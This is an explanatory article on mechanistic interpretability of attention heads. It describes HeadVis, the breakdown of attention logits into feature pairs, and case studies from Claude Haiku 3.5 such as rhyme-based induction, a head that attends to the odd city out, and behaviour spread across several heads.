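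A single weight matrix is no more reliable as evidence of what a model computes. Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers can have any one weight matrix in common and still compute different functions. But they do not think their results refute circuit analysis, which studies how the parts of one particular model work together.

Wen and colleagues also discuss whether readable heads are the important ones. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's heads one at a time and found that the most important head in a layer was usually not readable. Another group removed heads gradually while the rest of the model adapted, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable roles. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they define importance differently.

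### HeadVis and splitting logits into features

Real language models have no textbook solution to compare with, so researchers have to work out what a head does from examples and experiments. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this and tried on its model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows a head's attention on many texts instead of a few chosen for one task. The published code, Anthropic's *headvis*, samples texts from each tenth of the head's activation range, so the user also sees examples that activate the head only weakly. It ignores the first token when computing a head's maximum attention, because a sink there would otherwise hide everything else.

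HeadVis can also break down a single attention logit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the method. It relies on features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to be active on texts with something in common, such as the name of an aunt. Researchers find them by training a separate network to rebuild each vector from a small number of directions out of a very large set. A vector is then approximately a sum of features, and the logit becomes a sum over pairs:

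```
xᵢ ≈ Σ_f aᵢ(f) · v_f

logit(i, j) ≈ Σ_f Σ_g  aᵢ(f) · aⱼ(g) · ( v_f W_QK v_gᵀ ) / √d
```

Here v_f is the direction of feature f and aᵢ(f) is how active it is at position i. The part of the vector that the features do not reconstruct adds further terms, and rotary position encoding adds a dependence on the distance between positions.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". With invented numbers, the logit from the second "Mary" to "Sue" could break down as follows:

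| Feature at "Mary" | With "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" | With "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The heatmap's single bright cell reflects two separate mechanisms in the head, ordinary induction and one that matches a kind of name. Kamath and colleagues found strong interactions for both matching pairs and no strong contribution from the mixed pairs.

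The researchers tested the second reason on a simpler text about "Aunt Sally". They suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where the most involved heads compute their attention. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". This required changing 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, probably because later heads normally compensate for the change.

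### Induction on rhymes

In Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers mostly match exact tokens, while some in middle layers match looser relationships. Luger and colleagues noticed that one of these middle-layer heads, when the model read a poem, attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

The feature pairs explain this. The query at "gleam" included a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key at the line break included a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head therefore works like an induction head that matches sounds instead of tokens. Its OV circuit copies the line break as usual, making it more likely as the next token.

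Other heads matched opposites, corresponding items in two lists, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and words across languages. The induction score misses most of this because it counts only exact token matches. A head with a low score may still do induction on something other than tokens.

### One head with three behaviours

Earlier research had found that an early head in the same model helps track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues examined its attention on more varied text and found two other behaviours. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. The head also joins parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

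The head's attention patterns on years, word parts and line breaks could have been one behaviour, since different tokens can produce similar vectors. To check, the researchers projected the head's queries, keys and outputs for its strongest token pairs onto the directions in which each set varied most. The three types of token formed separate clusters in all three projections. This is good evidence that the head has several behaviours, but nobody has yet done the full test, which would split it into three heads and check that together they reproduce the original.

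When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986, although both the attention maps and the feature pairs had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. A handful of examples would be unlikely to reveal this limit.

Ablation is also harder to interpret when a head has several behaviours because, as Kadem and Zheng point out, removing the head disrupts them all at once.

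Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, look for separate functions in the weights instead. They use singular value decomposition, which writes W_QK as a sum of simple parts, each with one query direction and one key direction:

```
logit(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (xᵢ · u_k)(xⱼ · v_k) / √d
```

Each part acts as a channel that opens when one token matches u_k and the other matches v_k. Labelling these directions automatically can then describe a head without fitting it to a named type such as "induction head". However, a channel may not correspond to one behaviour, because the directions within each set are always at right angles and a head's real behaviours need not be.

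### A head without a clear description

Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues had studied how the model does this, using a question about the year the Second World War ended. Some heads attended to answer B, 1945, because a "correct answer" feature was active there. The researchers could move the model's answer to A or C by suppressing that feature at B and adding it at the other option.

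"Answer-selection head" would be too narrow a name for this head. None of the texts that activated it most strongly in HeadVis was a multiple-choice question, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters. Feature pairs had a common form whether the text was a multiple-choice question, a sentiment task or a dialogue. The key marked some content as relevant, the query indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the OV circuit then copied it.

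The features differed from task to task, so the head could still have been doing several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues therefore passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for the features that ended up closest to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. The same check on the year behaviour found only features about years.

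Luger and colleagues conclude that the head probably has one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced because they studied only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test. The description "attends to relevant content" could fit almost any text after the fact. A useful description would have to predict which token the head attends to in a new text.

### The odd city out

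In the fourth case, one middle-layer head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. The head seemed to avoid attending from one item to another that belongs with it.

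To test this, they generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. A head with no preference among the cities would do so in about 20% of them.

The head's weights explain the result. With the average subtracted, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of cities in other countries. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the relationship.

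The pattern was much less clear on natural text. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98% result is strong evidence for one mechanism in artificial sentences, but it does not show how much of the head's activity on natural text that mechanism explains.

### When the token is not what the head reads

In one natural example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. On a map labelled with tokens, this link looks like noise.

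The feature pairs showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a". The text described a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head attended from "a" to that name and wrote Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head read those features, so it linked Ivory Coast with Zambia. "Ivory" was the only mention of another country.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced it to 0.10. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The lower weights for Zambia and Lusaka support the idea that the head suppresses links within the same country. But the median is also far below 0.87, so something specific to Ivory Coast must have contributed.

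Such borrowed information is probably most common in the vectors of words with little meaning of their own. Cho and colleagues placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much each word's vector changed across them. The vectors of less informative words tended to change more, which suggests that these vectors contain more information from the context. A bright column over "a" or "he" is therefore harder to interpret from its label than one over "Newton".

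### Competition between keys

Feature pairs explain a logit, but the attention weight also depends on every other logit in the row. A head could use this to follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B":

| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of the first token | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A present | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A absent | none | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |

The logit of B and its breakdown into features are the same in both rows, so looking at B alone cannot explain why the head ignores it in the first. A researcher would have to compare all the keys in the row, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which competing keys matter. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads use such rules.

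### Behaviour spread over several heads

A behaviour can also belong to several heads at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found a clear case in the same small model in which it traced attention to sentence boundaries. One head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token and would normally be called the previous-token head, but other heads in its layer also attended to recent tokens.

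The researchers had divided the layer's weights into simple components that could extend across heads. One query component and one key component, both active on nearly every token, made several heads favour nearby tokens. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query components had no distinguishable effect. The "previous-token head" was thus the head in which this shared behaviour was most visible, and it also took part in the attention to sentence boundaries.

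Weak evidence suggested that the heads read mostly different parts of the residual stream. If so, several heads with similar stripes would look redundant in a heatmap even though they may move different information about the same token.

Some researchers call any behaviour spread over several heads attention superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reserves the term for layers that perform more computations than they have heads, which may not be true here. A single head can also have several behaviours without superposition because, as Luger and colleagues point out, it can write unrelated results in different directions, so later layers can tell them apart. A single neuron in a feed-forward block writes in only one direction, so later layers would need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

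Evidence for superposition in larger models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the attention layers in an 18-layer model, with 100,000 features that could each combine the attention maps of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this preliminary result as moderate evidence for superposition, but it could also arise if several heads shared a pattern, as in the previous-token case.

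Luger and colleagues still suspect that superposition occurs but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together.

### Why researchers still look

The strange link from "Knicks" to Kidd led to the test with 185 sentences. No existing score would have led anyone to look for a head that avoids related items. Luger and colleagues recommend browsing the heads of an open model for a few hours, because that is often enough to find a clear example of a theoretical problem.

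Looking at which heads are active can also correct a reasonable guess about how a model works. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found that one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not. A bright cell between the same two words could therefore mean "true" in one head and "false" in another. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

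The researchers then changed the "yellow" feature to "red" where these heads compute their queries. Attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They also inspected the attention maps for "18+5=23" and found that the same heads distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones.

Other researchers can now look for such heads in many more models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis pages on the website Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.
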